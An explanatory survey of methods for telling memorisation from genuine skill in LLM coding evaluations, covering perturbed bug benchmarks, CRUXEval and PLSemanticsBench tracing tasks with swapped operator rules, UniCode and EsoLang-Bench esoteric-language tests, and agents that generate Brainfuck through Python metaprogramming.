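*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) made similar changes to bugs in two Java benchmarks. Metamorphic testing means changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Here, the changes should have no effect. The researchers replaced names with synonyms and made small structural changes, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They chose changes that people had rated as natural.

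All seven models did worse on altered bugs from Defects4J, an old and widely copied benchmark. The drops ranged from 4.0 percentage points for GPT-4o to 16.0 for Llama 3.1. On GitBug-Java, which has bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did no worse after the changes, while GPT-4o-mini dropped 8.7 points. But these comparisons used only 37, 17 and 15 bugs, and the models could have seen these bugs too, because their training cutoffs were in October or November 2023.

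The way the researchers selected bugs also exaggerates the drops. For each model, they counted only bugs it fixed at least once in ten tries on the original code. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a certain bug on each try. It will succeed at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, and in those cases its recorded success rate will average 12.5%. Ten more tries on the unchanged bug would average 5%, so the rate would seem to drop by 7.5 points.

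StarCoder2's drop from 13.9% to 6.1% is about this size and may be mostly due to selection. The selection effect is much smaller for a model that usually succeeds, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell from 77.3% to 72.4%. Selection also can't explain why Claude fixed a bug in the jsoup library in all ten tries before the changes and in none afterwards.

De Koning and colleagues then checked whether the drops were larger on familiar code. For the four open models, they measured how predictable the original file was to each model. The drops were largest for the most predictable fifth of the bugs, as expected if the models had memorised them. For three of the four models, though, the drops grew again for the least predictable code, so models can evidently be fragile on unfamiliar code too.

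Renaming alone rarely hurt these models, but it did the most damage in SWE-bench. Differences between the tasks could explain this. De Koning and colleagues gave the model the faulty function and replaced its names with synonyms. The SWE-bench agents had to find the function in a large repository where the new names often had unrelated meanings.

### Measuring memorisation advantage

*Learned or Memorized?* tries to turn the effect of perturbations into a general measure. It defines memorisation advantage as

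$$\text{advantage}=\left|\,p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')\,\right|$$

where x is a problem from the training data, x′ is a similar problem that the model has not seen, and p is the probability that the model gives the answer y.

Evaluators usually don't know what a model has seen, so the paper measures sensitivity to perturbation instead. It changes each problem in five steps of increasing strength, asks for three answers at each step, and calculates the average performance m. Sensitivity is the largest drop from one step to the next:

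$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_{k}\,(m_k-m_{k+1})$$

Suppose a model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30 as the changes get stronger. Its sensitivity is 0.50, the size of the sudden drop in the middle. Another model scores 0.90, 0.78, 0.66, 0.54, 0.42 and 0.30. It loses just as much overall, but its sensitivity is only 0.12. The assumption is that memorised answers fail suddenly once the cue is gone, while general knowledge fails gradually.

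The researchers tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. For tasks described in English, they paraphrased the description. For tasks that supply code, they gave more and more variables random names. When writing code from a description, most models stayed below 0.4, and Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama were the lowest. The paper concludes that most models generalise well on basic code generation.

StarCoder's sensitivity on APPS was about 0.8, far higher than other models' sensitivity on APPS or its own on other benchmarks. The paper lists APPS among StarCoder's training data, so here the measure detected a known exposure. But the paper also lists CodeContests, another of the benchmarks, and StarCoder's sensitivity there was much lower. A low value is therefore weak evidence that a model has not been trained on a benchmark.

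Apart from StarCoder's peak on APPS, the models were generally more sensitive on MBPP than on the other code-generation benchmarks. This could reflect memorisation, since searches have found many MBPP solutions in training data. However, the paper notes that gaps in a model's knowledge can also cause high sensitivity. Sensitivity was even higher when the models wrote tests, mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, perhaps because the task is harder.

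The conclusion that most models generalise well is stronger than the method supports. Paraphrasing a description removes only one cue, and it barely reduced the advantage in Singh's experiment with leaked facts. The paper also measures performance by edit distance from a reference answer, so a correct program can score lower because it is written differently.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Defects4J had a fairly low sensitivity of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other bug-fixing benchmarks. The researchers take this as evidence against memorisation, though they add that a model that has seen very many copies of a bug might tolerate small changes to it. Their result is compatible with De Koning and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent contradiction, because *Learned or Memorized?* only renamed variables. De Koning and colleagues also found that renaming had little effect without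 structural changes.

### Removing the documentation

An evaluator can also remove parts of a repository instead of disguising it. *Code-QA-Bench* tests models with questions about ten of the SWE-bench projects under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model gets only the question. In the code-only condition, an agent can read the repository without its comments, built-in descriptions or documentation files. In the documented condition, the agent can read the whole repository. GPT-5.4 grades each answer for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the combined score runs from 0 to 1.

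The average scores of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were:

| Questions | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 that need documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The closed-book scores show how much the models already knew or could guess about these projects. They don't mean half the answers were right, because a model can earn marks for naming particular files and functions even when much of what it writes about them is wrong. On the questions that need documentation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's closed-book answers averaged 3.5 out of 5 for specificity but 2.4 for accuracy.

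Access to the code raised the average score on the first set of questions by 0.357. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most, rising from 0.442 to 0.892. This almost exactly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 0.560 without the code. A model's recall of a project is therefore a poor guide to how well it answers questions when it has access to the code.

Documentation barely raised the score on those questions, partly because the researchers had removed from the reference answers anything the code couldn't support. On the other set, it raised the score by 0.071.

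The code-only condition still allows recall, because an agent that sees the name `QuerySet` can recognise Django and remember what its documentation says. *Code-QA-Bench* suggests replacing the names as a further test. Chen and colleagues tried this on SWE-QA, a similar benchmark, using three other projects. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell only from 73.0 to 72.5, though it took 41% more steps. Neither benchmark fully separates memory from reading. *Code-QA-Bench* also relies on a single model as judge, with no human check.

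### How to run a perturbation test

The weaknesses in these studies suggest a procedure:

1. Check that the altered problem is equivalent by running the code. Give both versions the same inputs, including random ones, and compare the outputs. For a bug-fixing task, also confirm that the bug is still there and that the gold patch, altered in the same way, still fixes it. People should compare the descriptions, since running code won't reveal that a rewritten issue has lost a sentence.
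2. Measure the added difficulty. One way is to give programmers who don't know the problem either the original or the altered version, and compare their success rates and times. Another is to make the same change to problems from after the model's training cutoff. The estimated effect of familiarity is then (drop on old problems) − (drop on new problems). This works best when the model starts with similar scores on both sets, because a model that solves few new problems has little room to fall.
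3. Make several variants of each problem, so that one awkward rewrite doesn't decide the result. Choose the problems before looking at the model's results, and run the unchanged versions twice to see how much the score moves by chance.
4. Compare results problem by problem. Suppose that out of 500 tasks, 60 change from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass. The score drops by 8 points, with a 95% margin of about ±3.4. If only the final scores were available, the margin would be around ±6.
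5. Compare the drops across models, including one that is unlikely to have seen the problems. If every model drops by a similar amount, added difficulty is the likely reason. A model that drops far more than the others on a single benchmark, as StarCoder did on APPS, may have memorised it. A model that drops everywhere may just be fragile.
6. Save the wrong answers and count how many would have been right for the original problem.
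7. Generate new variants for each evaluation. Once a fixed set such as EvoEval is public, later models can train on it. Chen and colleagues create each new set of names from a random seed, so a model is unlikely to have met that version of the repository before.

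## Asking models to follow a program's rules step by step

An altered problem still requires a model to write code, so the model can still use library calls and idioms from its training. An evaluator can remove much of that help by giving the model a finished program and asking what it does on a given input. The model then has no solution to recall, because the program is already in the prompt. In the strictest version, the prompt also contains the language's semantics, which are the rules for what each construct does when it runs. The evaluator can then change some of those rules so that a model that assumes the usual ones gives wrong answers.

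The evaluator can ask for the output alone or for a full trace, which lists every step and the value of every variable after each one. A model may guess the output or infer it from the program's apparent purpose, but a trace of 20 steps is much harder to guess.

### Predicting what a short function returns

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the resulting output. It tests models on output prediction, where the model gets a function and an input and has to give the output, and on input prediction, where it gets a function and an output and has to find any input that produces that output.

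One function removes any a's from the end of a string and then any e's. The string "xxxxaaee" ends in e, so the first step does nothing and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 incorrectly answered "xxxx". When asked for an input that produces "xxxxaa", it correctly suggested "xxxxaae".

The researchers had an open model, Code Llama 34B, write about 100,000 functions, each built around one of 69 standard Python methods for text, lists and dictionaries. They ran the functions to get the outputs, discarded any that were long or needed difficult arithmetic, and picked 800 of the rest at random. They aimed for problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes.

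On CRUXEval, GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs and 67% of the inputs right when it answered directly, and 81.9% and 74.8% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Some of its mistakes seem to come from habit. Python's `removeprefix` takes a text and then the prefix to remove from it, but one CRUXEval function uses the name `prefix` for the text. GPT-4 reversed the two roles, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the name caused the error.

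CRUXEval also showed that a model can improve at writing code without improving at following it. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B with extra training on exercises derived from OpenAI's models. This training raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but WizardCoder did no better than Code Llama on CRUXEval. The exercises may have contained HumanEval problems, or they may have taught the model only to write short functions.

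A model that has seen a function may still predict the wrong output for a new input. Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama on nearly 140,000 examples like those in the benchmark, half of which used its own functions with different inputs. The model's accuracy levelled off below 70% on both tasks. Library knowledge still matters, because a model that hasn't learned what `removeprefix` does can't trace a function that calls it.

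Predicting the output of short, ordinary programs is now close to solved. The best recent figures come from *PLSemanticsBench*, a benchmark that Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. With no rules in the prompt, GPT-5-mini gave the right final values for 100% of 162 short programs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 93%. DeepSeek V3 correctly predicted 99.3% of outputs on LiveCodeBench programs before Le and colleagues changed the names in them. Both sets of programs differ from CRUXEval's. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models probably do at least as well. To tell strong models apart, evaluators have to make the programs longer or change the rules.

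### Changing the rules of Python

Most tests of generalisation give a model new inputs under the usual rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the kind of input and changed the rules. They describe a task as a function

$$f_w: X\rightarrow Y$$

where X is the set of inputs, Y is the set of outputs and w is the "world", the background rules that people normally take for granted. In ordinary arithmetic, w includes counting in tens, so 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, the same written sum is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same in both. If the two versions are equally hard, a model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well on them, and any gap measures how far it depends on the usual rules. Wu and colleagues call the altered versions counterfactual tasks.

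Their programming task uses ThonPy, an invented language that is identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. In the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the item at position 2 is 7 in Python and 8 in ThonPy. The researchers had models write HumanEval functions in ThonPy and predict what the HumanEval reference solutions would return under the new rule. For the prediction task, they removed the descriptions and gave every function the same uninformative name. They counted only the 113 test cases where the two ways of counting give different outputs, since a model that ignored the new rule could pass the others.

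A model might fail only because it didn't understand the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked simple questions alongside the main task, such as which letter is at position 4 of "qrstu". The answer is u in Python and t in ThonPy.

Across 11 tasks, which also included chess openings and guitar chords, GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 consistently did worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 mostly passed the comprehension checks, so misread instructions explain little of its drop. Familiarity seems to explain more, since all the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in GPT-4's arithmetic but did not close it.

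People might also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Wu and colleagues accept this for people under time pressure, but expect that most would manage with enough time. They also concede that no one can be certain two versions of a task are equally hard. ThonPy's rule of counting from 1 isn't new, since the languages MATLAB and R do the same.

A model could also take a shortcut by translating an altered task back into the usual rules. In ThonPy, it could subtract 1 from every position and then follow Python's rules. This doesn't always work, because Python also uses square brackets to look up dictionary entries, where nothing should be subtracted. The shortcut does work in other tasks, so a good score under altered rules may show only that the model can translate.

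### A small language with all its rules in the prompt

ThonPy still has all of Python's libraries. *PLSemanticsBench* uses a much smaller language called C*, a cut-down version of C. It has whole numbers, arithmetic, comparisons, `if` and `while` statements, and commands to leave a loop or stop the program. It has no functions or library, so the model doesn't need to know any library calls. The prompt gives the model a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it.

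The rule for adding two numbers looks like this, slightly simplified:

$$\frac{v_3=v_1+v_2}{\langle v_1+v_2,\ \sigma\rangle\rightarrow v_3}$$

The part above the line is a condition, and the part below is a step it allows. The symbol σ stands for the current values of all the variables. The plus sign below the line is a character in the program, while the one above it means addition. Writing v₁ − v₂ above the line is enough to make `+` subtract.

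Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations. The small-step version has 78 rules and breaks every calculation into small steps. Running `y = (x + 4)` takes separate rules to start evaluating the right-hand side, move to the left operand, look up x, add, and store the result. The other notation, called K, has 36 rules and needs only three for the same line, to look up x, add, and store the result.

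The benchmark sets three tasks:

- **Final state.** The model gives the value of every variable when the program ends. A single wrong value fails the program.
- **Rule choice.** The model gets one statement and the current values, and lists the rules that apply, in order. The researchers chose and edited the statements so that no variable changes before the last step.
- **Full trace.** The model lists every rule for the whole program, with the values of the variables after each one. The entire list must be right.

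The researchers then changed the rules in two ways. In the swapped version, familiar operators exchange meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". In the new-symbols version, a letter from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script replaces each operator and keyword, and the program does the same thing as before. Miceli-Barone and colleagues similarly exchanged `len` and `print`, but this changed only two names in a language the model otherwise knew.

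Before the main tests, the researchers checked that models could read the notation by asking them to match rules with plain-English descriptions in five-way multiple-choice questions. Most models were nearly perfect, and the two weakest scored about 80% to 90% on one version. For the stronger models at least, later failures must therefore come mainly from difficulty applying the rules.

### One program under normal and swapped rules

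Suppose x and y already exist, and the program is:

```c
x = 8;
y = (x + 4);
if (y > x) { y = (y * 2); } else { y = (y - 1); };
```

| Step | Normal rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 8` | x is 8 | x is 8 |
| `y = (x + 4)` | 8 + 4, so y is 12 | 8 − 4, so y is 4 |
| `y > x` | Is 12 greater than 8? Yes | Is 4 less than 8? Yes |
| `y = (y * 2)` | 12 × 2, so y is 24 | 4 ÷ 2, so y is 2 |

The final value of y is 24 under the normal rules and 2 under the swapped ones. Wrong answers to the swapped version can show where a model went wrong. An answer of 24 means it ran the program as ordinary C. If it applied every new rule except the one that makes `*` divide, it would answer 8. If it applied every new rule except the one that makes `>` mean "less than", it would take the other branch, where `-` now adds, and answer 5.

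With new symbols, the answer is 24 again. The model has to look up what each symbol means, but nothing in the program suggests a wrong meaning.

### Results on short programs

The 162 short programs are people's solutions to problems from LeetCode, HumanEval, MBPP and a similar collection, which the researchers adapted to C*. The median program has 19 lines, and the variables have random names. Under the small-step rules, the share of programs with a completely correct final state was:

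| Model | No rules given | Normal rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

If QwQ simply couldn't follow supplied rules, it should have failed with the new symbols too, since it could learn their meanings only from the prompt. It still solved 86% of the programs. The drop under swapped rules can be split into two parts:

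$$A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{swapped}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{unfamiliarity}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{swapped}})}_{\text{interference}}$$

A is the model's accuracy under each set of rules. Of QwQ's 91-point drop, 12 points come from unfamiliarity and 79 from interference, the tendency to give `+` its usual meaning despite the instructions. GPT-5-mini loses 1 point to unfamiliarity and 20 to interference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro both effects are about zero, so the claim in the paper's title, *LLMs Lean on Priors*, did not hold for the best model tested.

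The size of the interference also depends on how the rules are written. QwQ solved 71% of the swapped programs with the K notation but only 7% with small-step rules, and its interference was 11 points with K compared with 79. o3-mini did better with small-step rules, solving 63% compared with 41% under K. If an evaluator used only one notation, their choice could therefore greatly change their conclusion about how strongly QwQ depends on habit.

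Writing out the reasoning did not help models override the usual meanings. When Llama 3.3 70B reasoned in writing first, its score rose from 25% to 77% under normal small-step rules but fell from 5% to 2% under swapped ones. It evidently became much better at carrying out steps but applied the wrong rules.

The interference figure may include other effects. Swapping the meanings of operators without changing a program's text changes what the program computes. A loop may run more or fewer times, and a multiplication by zero becomes a division by zero, so some swapped programs could be harder to follow than the originals. A model may also recognise a well-known algorithm, despite the random variable names, and work out its result without following each line. That works under normal rules and with new symbols, but gives a wrong answer when the operators are swapped.

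The new symbols could have been harder to read because rare letters were split into several tokens. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini replacement symbols that were each a single token. Its accuracy under small-step rules went from 8.4% to 7.0%, so token splitting didn't cause its poor results. However, this test provides little evidence about the stronger models because GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was so low.

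The swap reduced models' accuracy less when they had to choose the right rules for one statement than when they had to calculate a final state. Under small-step rules, QwQ's accuracy at choosing rules fell from 49% to 44%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 80% to 81% and Gemini's from 94% to 96%. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that most models fail this task under swapped rules because they rely on the usual meanings. The results support this better for the K notation, where o3-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 65%. Under small-step rules, several models already did poorly before the swap, often because they confused closely related rules, such as the one for preparing an operand and the one for doing the calculation.

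### Longer programs and full traces

Length causes a separate problem. The benchmark has 165 programs that a language model translated from Codeforces solutions, with a median length of 106 lines. Another 165 come from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random but valid programs and is normally used to test compilers. These programs have a median length of 794 lines and are full of nested loops and conditions that serve no purpose. With no rules in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91% of the translated programs right and 73% of the fuzzer-generated ones. QwQ's score fell from 82% to 16%.

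The number of steps can't explain all of this, because the median trace is 180 steps for the translated programs and 190 for the fuzzer's. The fuzzer's programs have deeper nesting and far more code to search through, most of which may never run. Models were also less likely to be right on fuzzer programs that made more assignments, so keeping track of changing values is probably part of the difficulty.

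Rule changes also had a different effect on the fuzzer's programs:

| Model and notation | Normal rules | New symbols | Swapped operators | Unfamiliarity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, small-step | 55% | 23% | 17% | 32 points | 6 points |
| GPT-5-mini, K | 51% | 23% | 14% | 28 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, small-step | 69% | 47% | 39% | 22 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, K | 69% | 49% | 26% | 20 points | 23 points |

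Unfamiliar symbols barely lowered GPT-5-mini's score on short programs, but they lowered it by about 30 points on these long ones, several times more than interference did. Habit therefore explains failures on short programs well, but on long ones the models also struggled to keep applying rules that didn't conflict with anything they knew. Prompt length may partly explain this, since the new symbols roughly double the number of tokens in a typical fuzzer program.

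The scoring makes these failures look more complete than they were. Under normal K rules, Gemini got every variable right in 69% of the fuzzer's programs, but on average it got 94% of the variables in each program right. Under swapped rules, the two figures were 26% and 53%.

Even for short programs, only four of the 11 models produced any correct full traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, 35% under small-step rules, while GPT-5-mini's best was 20%, under K. Gemini scored 35% with both the swapped operators and the new symbols, and 32% under normal rules. That is a difference of about five programs out of 162, so changing the rules had no clear effect on its traces.

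A trace is correct only if every step is right, so small error rates add up quickly. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of 20-step traces, and 20 is the median length for the short programs. The format also requires small steps that are easy to leave out. A person adding 8 and 4, for example, doesn't consciously look up the left operand first, and may omit that step from a written account. Gemini found the correct final state for 99% of the same programs under normal rules, so it could usually work out a program's result even when it didn't list every small step correctly. A wrong trace is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstood the program, but a completely correct one is strong evidence that it can follow the rules.

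### Generating new tasks automatically

A fuzzer can produce any number of new programs, and an interpreter can run them to get the correct answers. This makes tracing tasks easy to replace once a benchmark has been public long enough to enter training data. Gu and colleagues suggest reusing their method of generating and filtering functions to make harder benchmarks as models improve. Code-writing tasks are harder to generate, because each new problem needs reliable tests and nobody has written a solution yet.

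Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) present one approach to that problem in *UniCode*. They used o4-mini to turn existing contest problems into new ones by changing the story, the rules or the size of the input, or by combining several algorithms. To find the right answers, they first had language models write slow but simple solutions, which they ran on small inputs. They then kept only the faster solutions that agreed with the slow ones, and took a majority vote among those on large inputs. On existing problems with known answers, 94.5% of the test cases produced this way were correct.

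One example starts from the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of rising numbers you can pick from a list without changing the order. In the list 3, 5, 5, 6, the answer is 3, from 3, 5, 6. The new version allows equal numbers, so the answer becomes 4. Only one comparison in the code has to change, from > to ≥. A model that answers 3 has solved the original problem instead of the new one. In another variation, the list can have 100,000 numbers. The standard solution takes about n² steps for n numbers, which here is about 10 billion, so the model has to find a faster algorithm.

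Models scored 31.2% lower on average on the new problems than on the originals. They handled new stories well but did much worse when the problem chained or combined algorithms. When they failed, they often reused the original problem's solution, an error Zheng and colleagues call "seed-problem regression". This resembles the interference in *PLSemanticsBench*, except that the model carries over a whole algorithm instead of the meaning of an operator.

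Added difficulty probably explains part of the drop, as with EvoEval's combined problems. The researchers also discarded new problems that every baseline model solved, which lowers the average. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, and the best, o4-mini on its high setting, solved 70.3% of the 492 problems.

### Whether tracing measures understanding

Gu and colleagues argue that a good model should be able to follow code as a strong programmer can, even if it could use a Python interpreter to run the program and read the answer. They also found that, among models without extra training on exercises derived from OpenAI's models, those that wrote code better tended to predict outputs better. But this correlation doesn't show that a model needs one ability for the other, since larger models tend to be better at both.

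Programmers who understand a program can do more than trace it. They know what it is for, how it behaves on inputs nobody has tried, and what would break if someone changed a line. Predicting one output tests only a small part of this. Input prediction comes somewhat closer, because the model has to reason backwards from a result. Programmers who need the exact result of 800 lines of nested loops run the code or use a debugger. A low score on the fuzzer's programs is better evidence that a model loses track of values over many steps than that it couldn't maintain a normal project.

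Tests with swapped rules penalise a skill that programmers value, which is recognising what a program is meant to do. A programmer who sees Euclid's method applied to 144 and 60 may recognise it and answer 12 without following the loop, and most people would count that as understanding. The loop continues while the second number `!= 0`. Under the swapped rules, `!=` means "equals", so the loop never starts and the program returns 144. A model that answers 12 understands what the program was written to do but hasn't followed the rules it was given.

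Following a program's rules matters more than recognising its purpose when the code doesn't do what it appears to do, as with most bugs, or when a project gives ordinary symbols its own meanings. Python, C++ and several other languages let programmers redefine `+` for new kinds of objects, and Thimmaiah and colleagues give an example in which `+` subtracts. Sometimes a reviewer can't run the code because part of it is missing or running it would be dangerous. A model that falls from 98% to 7% when familiar operators change meaning would be a poor choice for reviewing code like that, even if it writes ordinary Python well.

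An evaluator who wants to test whether a model can follow rules unaided has to turn off code execution. Otherwise, a coding agent could turn the 78 rules into a small interpreter and run the program on it. The agent would still have to read the swapped rules correctly, but the computer would keep track of the variables, which would remove most of the difficulty of long programs. Running the same tasks with and without tools would therefore help to show whether a model fails because it misapplies the rules or because it loses track of the variables.

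## Setting familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

A tracing test can show whether a model follows rules it has just read, but people mostly want models to write programs. To test that, an evaluator can ask for a solution to a well-known problem in a language that few people use. A model that has memorised a Python solution can't submit it, and its knowledge of Python's libraries no longer helps directly. The algorithm stays the same, so a model that understands it should in principle be able to learn the new language's rules from a guide and write the solution.

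Esoteric languages suit this purpose. People design them as puzzles or experiments, and they have little practical use and little public code. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, built a benchmark on five of them, which they released in March 2026 and later revised:

- **Brainfuck** has eight one-character commands that act on a row of numbers.
- **Befunge-98** programs are grids of characters, and the computer can move through the grid in four directions.
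- **Whitespace** uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Unlambda** has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- **Shakespeare** programs look like plays, and the characters' dialogue does the calculations.

All five languages can express any algorithm that Python can. In May 2026, GitHub listed 2,028 repositories tagged with Brainfuck and 11 tagged with Shakespeare. Python had 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. AI companies also have little commercial reason to train models on these languages.

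The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, with six tests per problem. The easy ones include adding two numbers and counting vowels, and the hardest include converting Roman numerals. These are textbook exercises, so a model may well have memorised the algorithms. Changing the language mainly stops the model from reusing memorised code. It doesn't do so completely, since one problem is to print "Hello World", a standard first program in Brainfuck tutorials.

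### A small Brainfuck program, traced

Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each of which starts at 0 and can hold a number up to 255. A pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer right and left, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads one character of input, and `.` prints one. The code between `[` and `]` repeats until the current cell is 0.

One model's first attempt at adding two numbers was:

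```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

For the input `5 7`, the program should print 12. Computers store characters as numbers, and the code for the character 5 is 53, while the code for a space is 32. The program runs like this:

| Commands | What happens | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads the character 5 | 53 | 0 |
| `>,` | Moves right and reads the space | 53 | 32 |
| `[<+>-]`, first pass | Adds 1 to the first cell and takes 1 from the second | 54 | 31 |
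| `[<+>-]`, 31 more passes | Repeats until the second cell is 0 | 85 | 0 |
| `<.` | Moves left and prints character 85, the letter U | 85 | 0 |

The loop adds the two cells correctly, but the values it adds are the character codes for a 5 and a space. The whole task takes one line in Python, but here a correct program has to skip the space, turn the characters into numbers, add them, and turn the result back into characters. It also has to handle negative numbers, as in the test with −50 and −25, and sums too large for one cell, as in the test with 100 and 200.

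### Scores without tools

The revised paper reports results for five models: GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting (xhigh), o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included a guide to the language with short examples. The models couldn't run code themselves.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi and Qwen missed one in each. In the five esoteric languages, GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. No model solved a problem above the easy level in any of the five, and none solved anything in Whitespace.

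The researchers tried five prompting methods. Adding three solved problems to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The best method let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results. Adding a second model as a critic brought no further improvement.

Every model scored zero in Whitespace, which is odd. The three solved examples came from the benchmark's own easy level and included "Hello World", so a model that had them in every prompt could have passed three problems by copying. The revised paper attributes the failures partly to visible characters in the answers, which the interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected, but it also describes Whitespace as a language that ignores visible characters. An introductory sentence would still have broken most programs, because the spaces between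 its words count as code. Even so, the zero scores are a reason to check the test as well as the models.

### From memorisation to unfamiliarity

The first abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* said that high scores on ordinary benchmarks "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The project page drew the same conclusion from the low scores on *EsoLang-Bench*. A second workshop version focused instead on how little the worked examples helped, and interpreted this as a limit on what models can learn from a prompt.

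The revision more modestly presents the benchmark as a measure of how well models solve problems in languages unlike most of what they trained on. It also improves the comparison by using the same 80 problems in every language. The earlier versions compared the esoteric-language scores with results of 85% to 95% on standard benchmarks such as HumanEval, which have different problems.

The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because a failure in Brainfuck doesn't show how the model produced its Python solution. To pass, a model has to find a working algorithm and then write it correctly:

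$$P(\text{pass})=P(\text{working algorithm})\times P(\text{correct code}\mid\text{working algorithm})$$

A model that had only memorised Python text would score low because it had no algorithm to carry over, and so could a model that understood the algorithm perfectly but couldn't write Brainfuck.

One prompting method helps to separate the difficulty of finding an algorithm from that of writing it in an unfamiliar language. The model first wrote the algorithm as numbered steps in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then translated it. GPT-5.4 solved four Brainfuck problems and seven Befunge-98 problems this way, compared with five and nine when it simply revised its code. If the main difficulty had been finding an algorithm, planning it separately should have helped. The errors also suggest that translation was the main difficulty. In Brainfuck, most failed programs ran but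 gave the wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of attempts weren't valid programs.

### The same problems with files and an interpreter

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to six coding agents (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. For each of the other four languages, an agent worked through all 80 problems in one session. It could edit files, run programs any number of times and reuse its files on later problems. It had three submissions per problem and never saw the contents of the hidden tests.

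The share of problems solved was:

| Agent | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 70.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3% | 13.8% | 88.8% | 21.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
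| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 81.3% | 7.5% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 11.3% | 76.8% |

Whitespace went from the language that no model could use to the easiest of the four. An agent with tools doesn't have to type invisible characters into its answer, because it can write a short script that puts them in a file.

The six averages span 88.4 points, while the same agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified are within 6.6 points of one another. An evaluator who saw only the Verified scores would have had no reason to expect such differences. The Verified scores come from the developers or an outside tester, so they don't all use the same harness. The Kimi comparison is also uncertain, because the researchers' settings for Kimi K2.5 list `kimi-k2-thinking`, which may be an earlier model.

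The results were stable. In two further sessions for each agent and language, no score changed by more than two problems. When Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 in a different harness, OpenCode, each solved one or two fewer problems. But GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, so this version of the test leaves almost no room to rank newer models.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

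The strongest agents mostly used metaprogramming for Brainfuck and Befunge-98. They wrote Python programs that printed code in those languages instead of writing it by hand. The instructions neither suggested nor forbade this.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions directly. For the fourth problem, adding two numbers, it submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python library for generating Brainfuck and used it to produce a program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests. It reused the library on later problems.

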